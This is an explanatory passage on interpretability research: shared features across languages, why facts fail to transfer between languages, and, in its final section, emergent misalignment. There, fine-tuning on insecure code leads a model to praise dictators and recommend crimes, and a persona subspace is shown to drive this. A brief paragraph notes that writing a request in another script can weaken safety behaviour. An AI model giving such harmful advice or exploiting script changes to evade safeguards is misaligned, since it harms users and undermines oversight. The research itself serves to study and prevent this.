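The effect of an intervention can depend on context in the same way. Suppose that steering adds 0.3 to the sum for "Christmas" before the ReLU. In a passage on tax law, the offset of −0.6 leaves the total at −0.3, so the output stays at zero and the direction appears to have no effect. In a passage that mentions "December" and "day" but not "Christmas", the total was already at zero, so the same steering raises the output to 0.3.

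## Do different languages use the same internal features?

"December" and "Christmas" overlap because they occur in the same passages, but the English "small" and the French "petit" appear together much less often, since most web pages use one language. A model could therefore learn a separate feature for each word. It could also learn a single feature for smallness, because much of what helps it predict English text about small things also helps with French. If it learns a single feature, an explanation based on English prompts may also hold in French. Researchers have found many shared features, but the amount of sharing depends on the model, the layer and how sharing is measured.

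### The opposite of "small" in three languages

In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and built an attribution graph for each prompt. All three graphs contained features for smallness and oppositeness that respond to many languages, and these led to features for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the prompt, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in French text, and helped select the English, French or Chinese word for "large".

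The groups that the team labelled multilingual contained 27 features. Twenty of them were active on all three prompts, but only ten appeared in all three graphs after pruning. A feature can therefore be active in every language and still have little influence on the answer in some of them.

The researchers then changed one part of the computation at a time. When they suppressed the antonym features and added synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", again from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Finally, when they replaced the early features that detect the prompt's language, the answer changed language but was still the opposite of "small".

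These swaps are good evidence that the three languages share part of the computation. However, the synonym features had to be about six times as active as on an ordinary synonym prompt, which may put the model in a state that real text never produces, though the swap took effect at a similar threshold across languages, about four times. The antonym features also seem to act partly by changing which tokens attention heads attend to, and attribution graphs cannot explain that step.

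To check more than one prompt, the team took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of active features for two versions, their overlap is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Two versions that each activate 400 features and share 200 would score 200/600, or 0.33. Because some features activate on almost any text, the team compared these scores with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Translations shared the most features in the middle layers, and features near the input and output were much more language-specific.

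Anthropic reports that Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. The difference was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, pairs that do not share an alphabet. This suggests that larger models share more features between languages, but comparing two models cannot separate the effect of size from that of other differences between them.

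### Varying the amount of English

Researchers who train their own models can control the mixture of languages. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained 12-layer models with about 178 million parameters on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the text, and the other four languages split the rest equally. In the 90% mixture, each of those four made up only 2.5%, or about 89 million of the 3.55 billion training tokens. They also trained a model on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English.

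The team trained cross-layer transcoders on activations sampled equally from the languages. For each transcoder feature, they counted the short text sequences in language $l$ on which it was active at least once, $A_l$. They turned the counts into shares $p_l$ and computed the entropy of the shares, divided here by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1:

$$p_l = \frac{A_l}{\sum_m A_m}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l .$$

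If 80% of a feature's active sequences are English and 5% are in each of the other four languages, the English term contributes $0.8 \ln(1/0.8) \approx 0.179$ and each of the others contributes $0.05 \ln 20 \approx 0.150$. The sum is 0.778, and dividing by $\ln 5 \approx 1.609$ gives 0.48.

| Share of active sequences by language | Score |
|---|---|
| 100% / 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.43 |
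| 80% / 5% / 5% / 5% / 5% | 0.48 |
| 20% / 20% / 20% / 20% / 20% | 1 |

A middling score is hard to interpret, because the mostly English feature scores only slightly higher than one that responds equally to French and German and to nothing else. A score near 1 does not show that a feature represents a shared meaning, since a feature for digits could be active equally often in all five languages.

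In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, highest in the middle and lower again towards the output. This pattern appeared in every mixture. The model without English also had it, with a peak in layers 5 and 6, so a model does not need English to develop shared features. Harrasse and colleagues call the shared space an architectural property. That claim seems too strong, because they tested few architectures and their four-layer models, trained on simple stories, had similar scores across all layers.

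Whether the models used shared features also depended on the kind of word they had to predict. They used groups of features active in several languages to complete a list of seasons, but relied mostly on language-specific groups to continue "It was a piece", which calls for a preposition. The right preposition depends on the grammar of the language, so a shared meaning would not be enough to predict it.

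In the last layers, the team found a few features that were active on 50–100% of the tokens in one language. They set one language's features to zero and added another's, with strengths taken from a translated prompt. The word in the new language then ranked much higher among the model's predictions. Making it the top prediction usually required further edits or a search over strengths, so these features only partly determine which language the model uses.

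The 90% English model also shows how a shared computation can fail in one language. When asked in Arabic for the opposite of "men", it tended to copy "men". The graph for the Arabic prompt lacked a group of features for men and women that appeared in most other languages. Strengthening that group and weakening the copying features produced the right answer. The researchers searched a wide range of strengths to find settings that worked, so the result is stronger evidence that the group can correct the answer than that its absence was the whole cause of the error.

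Part of the difficulty comes from how the tokenizer splits Arabic words. The team had trained it on equal amounts of all five languages, but its tokens matched meaningful parts of words far less often in Arabic than in English. The early layers had to reassemble the fragments before the shared features could activate.

### Does a model translate into English first?

Some researchers think that a model trained mostly on English answers a French question by converting it into something like English, working out the answer and converting it back. Harrasse and colleagues review evidence for this, including a study by Wendler and colleagues in which middle layers predicted English tokens before tokens in the target language. Schut and colleagues also found representations close to English regardless of the input language. Other evidence supports a language-neutral space instead. Brinkmann and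 colleagues found common feature directions for grammatical concepts across languages, and the swaps in Haiku and the model trained without English also support this view.

Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream before the last layer. This shows which token the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. Because every word in the vocabulary belongs to some language, the lens can't show a language-neutral concept directly, only the words that concept would make more likely.

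The lens can suggest translation where there is none. Suppose a model represents coldness with a direction $c$ that it uses equally in English and French, and the unembedding vectors for "cold" and "froid" have dot products of 3 and 2 with $c$. In a middle layer whose activation is just $c$, the lens gives "cold" a score of 3 and "froid" a score of 2, even on a French prompt. A later layer adds a French feature that lowers "cold" by 2 and raises "froid" by 2. The final scores are 1 and 4, so the model answers in French without using any feature specific to English.

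Haiku seems to work somewhat like this. Its multilingual features had stronger direct effects on English words, while words in other languages depended more on language-specific output features. The researchers concluded that the representation is multilingual but English is the default output. If they are right, the logit lens detects a real advantage for English, but that advantage does not show that the model translates its input into English.

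Counting shared features avoids this bias towards English words, but the result depends on the model and the feature dictionary. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, compared five models on school mathematics problems in six languages. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved in all six languages, and they trained SAEs with 128 active features per token. They then took the features active in both of two languages, replaced their values in one language with those from the other, and checked whether the most likely next token changed.

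| Model | Features active in both languages | Features swapped, approximately | Tests in which the top token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 5–8 | 9–18% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 15–80 | 17–36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 17–66 | 13–38% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 112–124 | 18–63% |

The ranges cover the layers tested in each model. The fifth model, Phi-3-mini, shared 1–17%. The last column is not a fair comparison between models, because a swap changed many more features in Gemma than in Llama. But the Gemma results do show that high overlap does not make the features interchangeable. At layer 15, about 96% of the active features were the same in both languages, yet swapping their values still changed the top token in 63% of tests.

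Gemma's high overlap may also have little to do with the particular problem. In one control test, Bogdanov and Huang took the replacement values from a different problem, and those values disrupted the output about as much as values from the same problem in another language. In other models, they found that training an SAE to encode translations more similarly could raise geometric similarity without making the features more interchangeable.

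Much of the dispute therefore comes from the choice of measure. The logit lens is biased towards languages whose words are easiest to read from a shared direction, and overlap counts can include features that respond to almost any text. Interventions test whether the model uses a feature, but only on the chosen prompts and at the chosen strength. Some of the disagreement probably comes from real differences between models, since sharing rose steadily with depth in Qwen but stayed low throughout the tested layers of Llama.

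### When does the model choose the output language?

Even if a model uses language-neutral features, it still has to choose a language for its answer. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) studied this choice with activation patching. They selected sentences that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the activation at the last token of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied activations from good runs on different sentences. If both patches have the same effect, the effect does not depend on the content of the sentence.

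In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, patching in activations from runs with English as the target language had little effect before layer 15. The researchers scored each output from 0 to 100 by its similarity to the correct English translation. Patching raised the score by about 8 points at layer 15 and 28.5 at layer 16. The gain was nearly the same when the activation came from a different sentence, so the patch at layer 16 changed the output language without transferring that sentence's content.

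Content began to transfer between languages at layer 17. The clearest evidence comes from multiple-choice reading questions that the model had answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Patching activations from the correct run into the incorrect one gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Patching in activations from a different question gave at most about 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

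For most target languages other than English, the patch could change the output language only at layers 22 to 24, and it succeeded less often. It changed at most 44% of outputs when the target pair was Khmer and Chinese, and at most 12% when it was Norwegian and Swedish. The three stages occurred in the same order in two other models. In Qwen3.5-9B, English emerged at layer 18, content at layer 19 and the specific target language at layer 28. In Llama-3.1-8B, they emerged more gradually, at layers 13, 14 and 24.

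So a default towards English can be in place before the content, but the choice of another language usually comes later. This fits a neutral space with English as its default output, but does not show that the content itself takes an English form. The default may also look stronger in these experiments than it is in ordinary use, because the experiments patched runs that the model had translated badly, and a weak signal for a language such as Kashmiri may be easy to override.

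These layer numbers mark the point at which one position in the prompt carries enough information to change the answer. The model may represent the target language in earlier layers or at other positions. In Haiku, replacing language-detecting features in the first few layers changed the output language, and in the five-language models, the late language features receive information from early ones. An early layer can therefore detect the language even though a patch at the last position changes the answer only in much later layers.

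SAE features would have given a misleading picture of the English default. Qian and Scherrer chose features associated with each language, then removed those for the original language and added those for English. Only 0–5% of outputs were in English, the same as the baseline, whereas patching in whole activations or averages produced English in 76–97% of outputs. In Gemma, the SAEs reconstructed the activations quite accurately, so poor reconstruction is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The researchers may have missed the relevant features, or the SAE dictionary may not divide this direction into just a few features.

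### Script or grammar?

A component that responds to Hindi may be responding to the language or only to its writing system. The two are almost perfectly correlated in ordinary text, because most published Hindi uses the Devanagari script. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) separated the two by converting text in Hindi, Chinese and other languages into Latin letters, without changing the words or their order.

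The team used entropy to select neurons and SAE features active mainly in particular languages, separately for the original and the converted text. The two sets usually had an overlap $J$ below 0.3, and the sets for converted text had almost no overlap with those for English. Latin letters alone therefore did not make the model process Hindi with its English-specific units.

Shuffling the words within each sentence had a much smaller effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai, the overlap between the sets for normal and shuffled text often exceeded 0.7. SAE features for several languages in Latin script were less stable. The language-specific units thus depend more on the written form of a text than on its word order. But shuffling leaves word endings intact, so the experiment does not rule out sensitivity to other parts of grammar.

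Unfamiliarity with converted text does not seem to explain the result, because the separation persisted in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which Verma and colleagues found could translate such text fairly well. The result is also consistent with the evidence for shared features. The researchers selected only units that favoured particular languages, which would have excluded any feature equally active in every language.

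Ablations suggest that the script-specific neurons help determine which language the model writes. In Llama-3.2-1B, the team took neurons selected only for Hindi in its own script and replaced their activations with their averages on English text. The model switched to writing fluent English, so although perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell to 31% of its original value, the drop does not reflect better Hindi. In Llama-3-8B, ablating such neurons raised perplexity almost eightfold. Ablating neurons selected for both forms of Hindi changed perplexity by only about 5% in Llama-3.2-1B.

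### Testing an explanation beyond English

A researcher may be able to study a shared feature once and apply the result to several languages, but editing that feature can also affect all of those languages, including ones she never tested. If she removes a feature for medical advice based on English prompts, French answers about medicine might get worse, or they might stay the same because the French computation relies on other features. She cannot tell from the English results which will happen. Checking that the feature is active in French would not settle it either, since several of Haiku's features were active on all three prompts but affected the answer on only some.

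An edit strength chosen in English may not work in other languages. In the made-up example, steering by $\alpha$ along the direction for coldness adds $3\alpha$ to the score for "cold" and $2\alpha$ to the score for "froid". If "cold" and "froid" each start 5 points behind the top-scoring word in their language, $\alpha = 2$ makes the model say "cold" but not "froid". A researcher who tested the edit only in English would think it worked, while one who tested it only in French might conclude that the feature had no role. Shared features also do not guarantee that a fact the model learned in one language will be available in another.

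Tests should vary the script as well as the language. Verma and colleagues suggest that separate processing of different scripts may help explain why changing a request's script can alter a model's safety behaviour, but they did not test this directly. Suppose an edit blocks 95% of harmful requests in English, 90% in French, 40% in Hindi and 10% in Hindi written with Latin letters. Testing only in English would give a coverage of 95%, while the average over the four conditions is about 59%.

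## Why can a fact learned in one language be missing in another?

Models regularly fail to answer a question in one language when the answer appeared in training text in another. This happens even in models that use the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. One possible reason is compartmentalization, in which a model learns the same content separately for each form it appears in. If a model has learned a fact this way, the component that recalls it in English may play no part when the model answers correctly in Arabic.

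This is hard to study in models trained on ordinary web text, because nobody can count how often a given fact appears there in each language. A model that correctly answers an Arabic question about where Einstein died may have learned the fact from Arabic text, or it may have transferred it from English. Researchers have therefore started training models on facts they made up.

### Counting exposures to invented facts

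In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) built a set of 2,048 facts about invented things, such as a spice called Arqous that comes from celery stalks. They had a language model state or imply each fact in 200 to 300 short texts per language, written as advertisements, news items or forum replies. They also prepared five multiple-choice questions per fact and kept them out of training. They spelled each name in the language's own script, so the English and Arabic names shared no tokens.

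The team mixed these texts into ordinary pretraining data, half of it English and half Arabic or Russian. They divided the facts into 16 groups of 128, one for each combination of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in English and in the other language. The facts in one group, for instance, each appeared about 1,000 times in Arabic and never in English. The smaller models had 360 million parameters and were trained on about 7.2 billion tokens, and the larger ones had 7 billion parameters and were trained on about 140 billion.

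After training, the team fitted a straight-line model to the accuracy on the questions in language $A$:

$$\mathrm{acc}_A(f) = \alpha + \beta_A N_A(f) + \beta_B N_B(f) + \varepsilon .$$

Here $N_A(f)$ and $N_B(f)$ are the numbers of exposures to fact $f$ in each language, so $\beta_A$ is the accuracy gained per exposure in the language of the question and $\beta_B$ the accuracy gained per exposure in the other one. The transfer score from $B$ to $A$ is

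$$100 \times \frac{\beta_B}{\beta_A}.$$

Suppose the questions are in Arabic, $\beta_A = 0.0004$ and $\beta_B = 0.00002$. A hundred Arabic exposures raise accuracy by 4 percentage points, and a hundred English exposures raise it by 0.2. The score is 5%, so the model needs 20 English exposures to gain as much as from one Arabic exposure. Because the score is a ratio, a model that simply learns every fact faster does not get a higher score.

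Averaged over both directions, the small English–Arabic model scored 0.9% and the English–Russian one 1.9%. The 7-billion-parameter English–Arabic model scored 5.9%. A score of 0.9% means that it takes about 110 exposures in the other language to match the effect of one in the language of the question.

The rise from 0.9% to 5.9% is weak evidence that size helps. The 95% confidence interval for the small model runs from −5.5% to 7.4%, and Gaber and colleagues trained each model only once. The straight line is also a rough fit, because accuracy climbs quickly over the first few hundred exposures and then levels off. When they fitted a logarithmic curve instead, the scores were 0.15% for the small model and 0.09% for the large one. They prefer the straight line because its coefficients are easier to interpret, but both fits indicate that hardly any factual knowledge transferred between languages.

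The bilingual model predicted English text slightly better than a model trained on the English half alone (a perplexity of 19.5 against 20.5). Training on Arabic text therefore seems to have improved the model's English without making the facts available in English.

### Two copies of English

Arabic and English differ in script, grammar and vocabulary, so these results do not show which difference is responsible. To isolate one of them, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English, treated as separate languages. The first copy used the usual token numbers, from 0 to 65,535. The second added 65,536 to each number, so if "apple" was token 500 in the first copy, it was 66,036 in the second. Each number has its own embedding, and nothing marked the two numbers as the same token.

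The transfer score was −2.6% for the small model and −1.5% for the large one, both effectively zero given the noise. It was still near zero, at −0.1%, when both copies contained the same documents apart from the invented facts. So separate tokens are enough to prevent transfer, even when grammar, subject matter and the way words divide into tokens are identical.

The problem was visible in the embeddings, where the model had learned much the same arrangement of words twice, in unrelated positions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical, the similarity between matching tokens in the two copies was 0.012. A single linear map fitted from one copy to the other raised the similarity to 0.56 for matching tokens not used in the fitting.

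They then gradually linked the copies by making each pair of matching tokens share a fixed fraction of their embedding entries. The right-hand column of the table shows the same test for English and Arabic, where each Arabic word is paired with an English translation.

| Share of the embedding tied | Transfer, two copies of English | Transfer, English and Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.6% | 1.0% |
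| 50% | 82.7% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 95.8% | 9.6% |
| 100% | 100% (by definition) | 12.6% |

In cloned English, transfer jumps somewhere between 20% and 50%. The jump's exact height is uncertain because a second set of invented facts about people with common names gave 57.9% at the halfway point. For English and Arabic, tying half of each embedding had almost no effect.

Giving matching tokens identical embeddings at the start, then letting those embeddings change freely during training, produced a score of 78.6%. Training can therefore use a correspondence supplied at the start, though the matched embeddings can still drift apart.

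### Writing Arabic with English tokens

The last row of the Arabic column comes from word-wise translation. Before training, software replaces every Arabic word with an English one from a large dictionary but keeps the Arabic word order and grammar. A sentence about a small boy using a dictionary becomes "used the boy the small dictionary". The replacement is reversible because an added number distinguishes Arabic words that share an English translation.

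This raised the transfer score from 0.9% to 12.6% in the small English–Arabic model, from 5.9% to 12.5% in the large one, and from 1.9% to 23.3% for English and Russian. Two controls show that the meanings have to match. With a shuffled dictionary, which maps Arabic words to unrelated English ones, the English–Arabic score was 3.0%. Spelling Arabic in Latin letters without translating it gave −0.3%.

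Gaber and colleagues conclude that separate tokens are the main barrier to transfer between languages. The cloned-English result supports this, but the Arabic result is less clear. Translating with a dictionary changes the tokens, but it also shows which words mean the same, which the model would otherwise have to learn from the text. Even then, most of the gap remained, and its size depends on how it is estimated. After word-by-word translation, 1,000 exposures in one language are worth 126 in the other on a straight-line estimate and about five on a logarithmic one. The ranking of the conditions is much more certain than the percentages.

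### Biographies, quizzes and up to eight copies

A few months earlier, Howe and Wingate had used the same token trick in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) to measure how much separate learning hinders training. They trained models of 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters on up to eight copies of English. With more copies, models took longer to reach a given loss and ended with a higher final loss. One model of 42 million parameters needed five times as many training steps with eight copies as with one. Replacing the second copy with random tokens had no such effect on English, so the harm seems to come from learning a second set of patterns with the same limited parameters.

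When Howe and Wingate gave matching tokens the same initial embeddings, training on several copies went as well as training on one. So a solution that shares everything across the copies exists, but standard training from a random start did not reach it, even after a million steps. Gaber and colleagues found incomplete transfer after the same step, but they tested facts that appeared at most about 1,000 times in training, whereas Howe and Wingate measured loss averaged over ordinary text, which rare facts barely affect.

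Howe and Wingate tried to remedy this by training models on synthetic translations, in which a passage appeared in one copy of English and then again in another. The models soon predicted the second half almost perfectly, whatever the number of copies. But in a model with 14.7 million parameters, the translations didn't improve the loss on ordinary text until there were eight copies, when it suddenly fell. Howe and Wingate call this a phase transition. It depends on the number of copies, so a model with two copies would not necessarily reach it by training for longer.

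At about 1 billion parameters, the effect also depended on the share of translations in the data. With eight copies, the loss improved only when that share rose from a quarter to a half. With two copies, more translations made the loss slightly worse. Stronger weight decay lowered the transition to six copies when three quarters of the data were translations. An extra training objective that pulled together the activations for matching passages removed over 80% of the penalty with six or eight copies, about a quarter with four, and none with two. Howe and Wingate do not know why more copies help. Perhaps sharing saves more when there are more copies to store, but nobody has tested that.

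These experiments show that a model can translate well between two forms without storing their content together. To translate between copies of English, a model only has to look up the matching token at each position, which doesn't require connecting anything else it knows about the two copies.

Compartmentalization also occurs within one language. Howe and Wingate invented 15,000 people and presented the same facts about them as short biographies and as question–answer pairs. A model with 35 million parameters that saw only the biographies recalled 83.8% of the facts when continuing a biography. Adding the question–answer pairs encoded in separate tokens cut this to 51.5%, and adding them in ordinary shared tokens cut it to 18.8%. In both mixed conditions, the model answered almost all the questions correctly. Sharing tokens made the two formats compete more, at least in a model too small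 to store everything.

The evidence from this study is weaker for real languages. On English and Chinese Wikipedia, models with 87 to 620 million parameters did only slightly better with an ordinary tokenizer than with completely separate tokens for each language. The researchers stopped these runs early, after 5,000 steps, so they make no claim about larger or longer-trained models.

### When knowing the language helps to guess the answer

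Separate tokens are one way to make languages easy to tell apart. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Blum, Filippova and colleagues, 2025) tested the broader idea that a model separates two languages when they are easy to tell apart and knowing the language helps it predict the content. Spanish text mentions Madrid more often than German text does, so a model that has not yet learned where anyone was born can still improve its guesses by using the language of the text. If it learns to do this early, it may later store people's birthplaces separately for each language.

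The team trained models of about 2 million parameters on where and when invented people were born and died. Each fact appeared in sentence templates from one or both of two artificial languages. Names, cities and years were spelled the same in both. The models recalled over 99% of facts in the language they had learned them in, but between 40% and 100% in the other.

The researchers then changed one condition at a time. When they added new facts so that each city and year was equally common in both languages, transfer improved, even when no fact appeared in both. When they added the same facts in a way that exaggerated the imbalance, transfer got worse. They also switched to a tokenizer that split text into single letters, which makes a language harder to recognise. Transfer was better when both languages used lower case than when one used capitals.

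To connect this to internal representations, Blum and colleagues compared the activations for a fact across languages with those for the same fact within one language:

$$\text{unification} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathrm{sim}(X, Y)}{\mathrm{sim}(X, X)}\right],$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the sets of activations for one fact in the two languages, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is their average cosine similarity. A fact with a similarity of 0.6 across languages and 0.8 within one would score 0.75. Across training runs, this score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy in the other language.

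That correlation does not show that similar activations cause transfer, because putting more facts in both languages increases both similarity and transfer. The experiments that changed the data are better evidence about causes, but they used toy languages with one kind of sentence. Blum and colleagues found that four open models gave answers more consistent with their English ones in languages that share more tokens with English, with an average correlation of 0.69. Those languages also tend to be related to English in other ways.

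### How shared features can coexist with separate facts

Anthropic's experiments showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same computation across languages. In the experiments with invented facts, almost nothing a small model learned in one language helped it answer in another. These results can both be right, partly because activations can be similar across languages without containing the same fact.

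*Lost in Multilinguality* (2025), a study of factual recall in two multilingual models, compares activations for a question in one language with those for three kinds of question in another. Around layer 9, "the capital of Canada" was about as similar to "the capital of Spain" in the other language as to its own translation. Similarity fell only when the relation changed as well, for instance to "the official language of Spain". At that depth, the languages share the idea of asking for a capital, but a model could share that idea and still store each country's capital separately for each language. Cloned English is a starker case, since the two arrangements of words matched well but no facts transferred between them.

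Recalling a fact also takes several steps. The model has to recognise the name, retrieve what it knows about the thing named, and express the answer in the right language. The antonym experiment used a common word that Haiku had surely seen many times in each language. The model could fail to recognise a new name in an unfamiliar script, even if all the later steps were shared between languages. Some evidence from large models supports this. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) translated questions but kept the names in their original language. For Google's Gemini 2.0 models, this closed 60–70% of the gap in accuracy between languages.

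Transfer also depends on how well the model knows the fact in the first language. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a model with 572 million parameters that had learned English and continued its training on Persian web text, after deleting every sentence that named the subject of any of 500 real facts. When tested in Persian with five similar options, the model picked the right answer for 39.9% of the facts it knew in English and 24.4% of those it did not. Before the Persian training, the figures were 27.5% and 24.1%, so a modest amount of knowledge had transferred from English.

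Transfer was close to its lowest level for subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English text, and reached 46–51% for those that appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times. Oji and colleagues did not vary these frequencies, and famous subjects may be easier for other reasons. But the experiments with invented facts used at most 1,000 exposures, which may partly explain why they found so little transfer. The order of training also differed, since the Persian model was trained on English before any Persian.

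The strongest challenge to separate storage comes from much larger models. Piratla and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 questions based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. Answers in other languages usually scattered around the answer in the article's language. For an organisation founded in 1992, guesses at the year varied widely, but their average was about right. The researchers reasoned that if a fact were stored only in Hindi, answers in Hebrew should be unrelated guesses. Combining ten answers per question brought the languages into agreement on an estimated 90% of questions, and on about 95% in a multiple-choice test with mixed languages.

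This is good evidence that these models often have some access to the fact from both languages but are less confident in one. It does not show that they learned the fact in only one language, because a fact that only the Hindi Wikipedia contains can still appear in English elsewhere on the web. Low confidence alone also cannot explain the results from small models. Gaber and colleagues took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so a model that weakly favoured the right answer would usually still have got the question right. Piratla and colleagues do not establish why answers vary more in some languages.

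The evidence for these explanations varies. Experiments have confirmed that separate tokens can prevent transfer in cloned English, and that in toy models it matters how easy and how useful it is to recognise a language. Frequency and unfamiliar names plausibly play a role in larger models, but their effects are less well isolated. It is conjecture that larger models or longer training would eventually join the separate copies. A 7-billion-parameter model did no better than a small one on cloned English, but nobody has run the invented-fact test on a model as large as those companies now deploy.

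### One fact shared, another stored twice

A model can transfer some kinds of fact between languages better than others. One model that Blum and colleagues trained answered questions about years of birth and death perfectly across languages, but not questions about cities, although it answered both perfectly within each language. Correct answers in two languages also don't prove that a fact transferred, because the model may have stored it twice. *Skill Issue* (2026), a study of how abilities vary between languages, cites earlier work in which models often had.

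Suppose that removing a group of neurons stops a model from correctly naming Canberra as Australia's capital in English, but not in Arabic. The model may have a separate Arabic copy of the fact, or a second pathway may serve both languages. A researcher could distinguish between these by finding the neurons that matter in Arabic and checking whether removing them harms the English answer. If the first removal had eliminated both answers, that would suggest a shared component for Canberra, but it would be little evidence about a less famous city. A researcher who claims that certain neurons store capitals "in any language" should report how widely this holds across many capitals, both common and obscure.

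## Why does training on one narrow subject change behaviour on others?

A habit that a model learns from one subject can appear in many others, even though the model may learn a fact in Arabic and fail to use it in English. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues took a language model that already had safety training and fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when answering questions unrelated to code. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples.

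The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, and in 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

"Emergent Misalignment" also includes a control that used nearly the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. The code therefore can't be the whole cause, and what the training examples imply about the writer's intentions seems to matter.

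Attribution is difficult because the model is trained in two stages. If a researcher finds a direction that is much more active after the harmful fine-tuning, fine-tuning may have created it, or it may have already existed after pretraining and become active in more situations.

### Two accounts of the spread

One explanation, which Nadaf calls the inference account, is that fine-tuning changes what kind of author the model imitates. Pretraining text comes from many authors, and someone who gives reckless advice on one subject is probably more likely than average to be reckless on others. A model that represents such traits can use them to predict text on any subject.

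A hypothetical calculation shows why the security-course control would matter. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that a set of answers comes from a careful author, and that a reckless author is three times as likely to write insecure code. Ten insecure answers multiply the odds of a reckless author by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, so the odds become almost 600 to 1 that the author is reckless. In a security course, a careful teacher would write the same code, so the examples barely change the odds. Gradient descent does not carry out this calculation, but if the model already has a feature for recklessness, making it more active could be an easy way to lower the loss.

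The other explanation, which Nadaf calls the accumulation account, needs no author. Suppose a model's score for insecure code is $w^\top a$ and its score for a harmful answer to a question about boredom is $w^\top b$. Here $a$ and $b$ are its activations on the two prompts, each of length one, and $w$ is a set of weights that both scores use. A training step that adds $\eta a$ to the weights raises the first score by $\eta$. It also changes the second:

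$$(w + \eta a)^\top b - w^\top b = \eta\, a^\top b .$$

If $a^\top b = 0.2$, the score for the harmful answer rises one fifth as much as the score for insecure code, even though no training example mentioned boredom.

The two accounts partly overlap, because a recklessness feature that is active on both prompts would contribute to $a^\top b$. They differ on whether most of the spread passes through a representation of the author's character, and whether the model had that representation before the harmful fine-tuning.

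### Removing and adding a persona subspace

Nadaf looked for such a representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters. He had the model write a response under a neutral instruction, then ran the model on that response twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as carefully cautious. Since the response was identical, the difference between the two sets of activations came from the description of the speaker.

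He averaged these differences over the tokens of each response and kept the four main directions for each of four domains, including medicine, finance and code. He then compared the domains. If the columns of $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the perpendicular directions for two domains, their overlap is

$$\frac{1}{4}\lVert U_A^\top U_B \rVert_F^2 ,$$

which is 1 when they span the same subspace and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average was 0.513, or 657 times the value expected from random subspaces.

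That ratio makes the result look stronger than it is, because random subspaces hardly overlap in 5,120 dimensions. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more between domains, at 0.801. A better comparison takes the core shared by the persona subspaces and the core shared by the style subspaces, and these two cores overlapped by only 0.182. The persona directions therefore have a stylistic component but are mostly distinct from style.

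Next, he fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing the subspace from its activations at every step. A judge model rated 27.7% of the fine-tuned model's answers as misaligned but coherent without this intervention, and 0.0% with it. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension left the rate at 27.5%.

Adding the subspace to the original model, with no harmful fine-tuning, caused misaligned responses. Their rate rose with the strength of the addition, reaching 45.4% while at least 98% of responses remained coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment.

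Nadaf intervened in both directions on a subspace he had fixed before training any misaligned model, which is much better evidence than a correlation. But a trained model can also express the behaviour in other ways. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model generated answers, misalignment fell by about 36%. The removal may also have been less effective at that stage.

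### Why the weights show so little

Nadaf then removed the subspace from the gradient, so that the matrices he was training could not learn to write along it. This filter clearly didn't help, since the misalignment rate was 26.6% with it and 26.7% without it. This experiment trained fewer matrices than the one on activations, so each result is comparable only with its own control.

Fine-tuning may change an early layer so that it writes some other direction, which the existing weights of a later layer convert into the persona directions. This would explain why the subspace matters so much in the activations and so little in the updates, and the filter would not block that route. Consistent with this, the persona component made up only 0.3% of the total weight change in models that other researchers had already misaligned. A researcher who ranked directions by how much the weights had moved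 along them would probably overlook this component.

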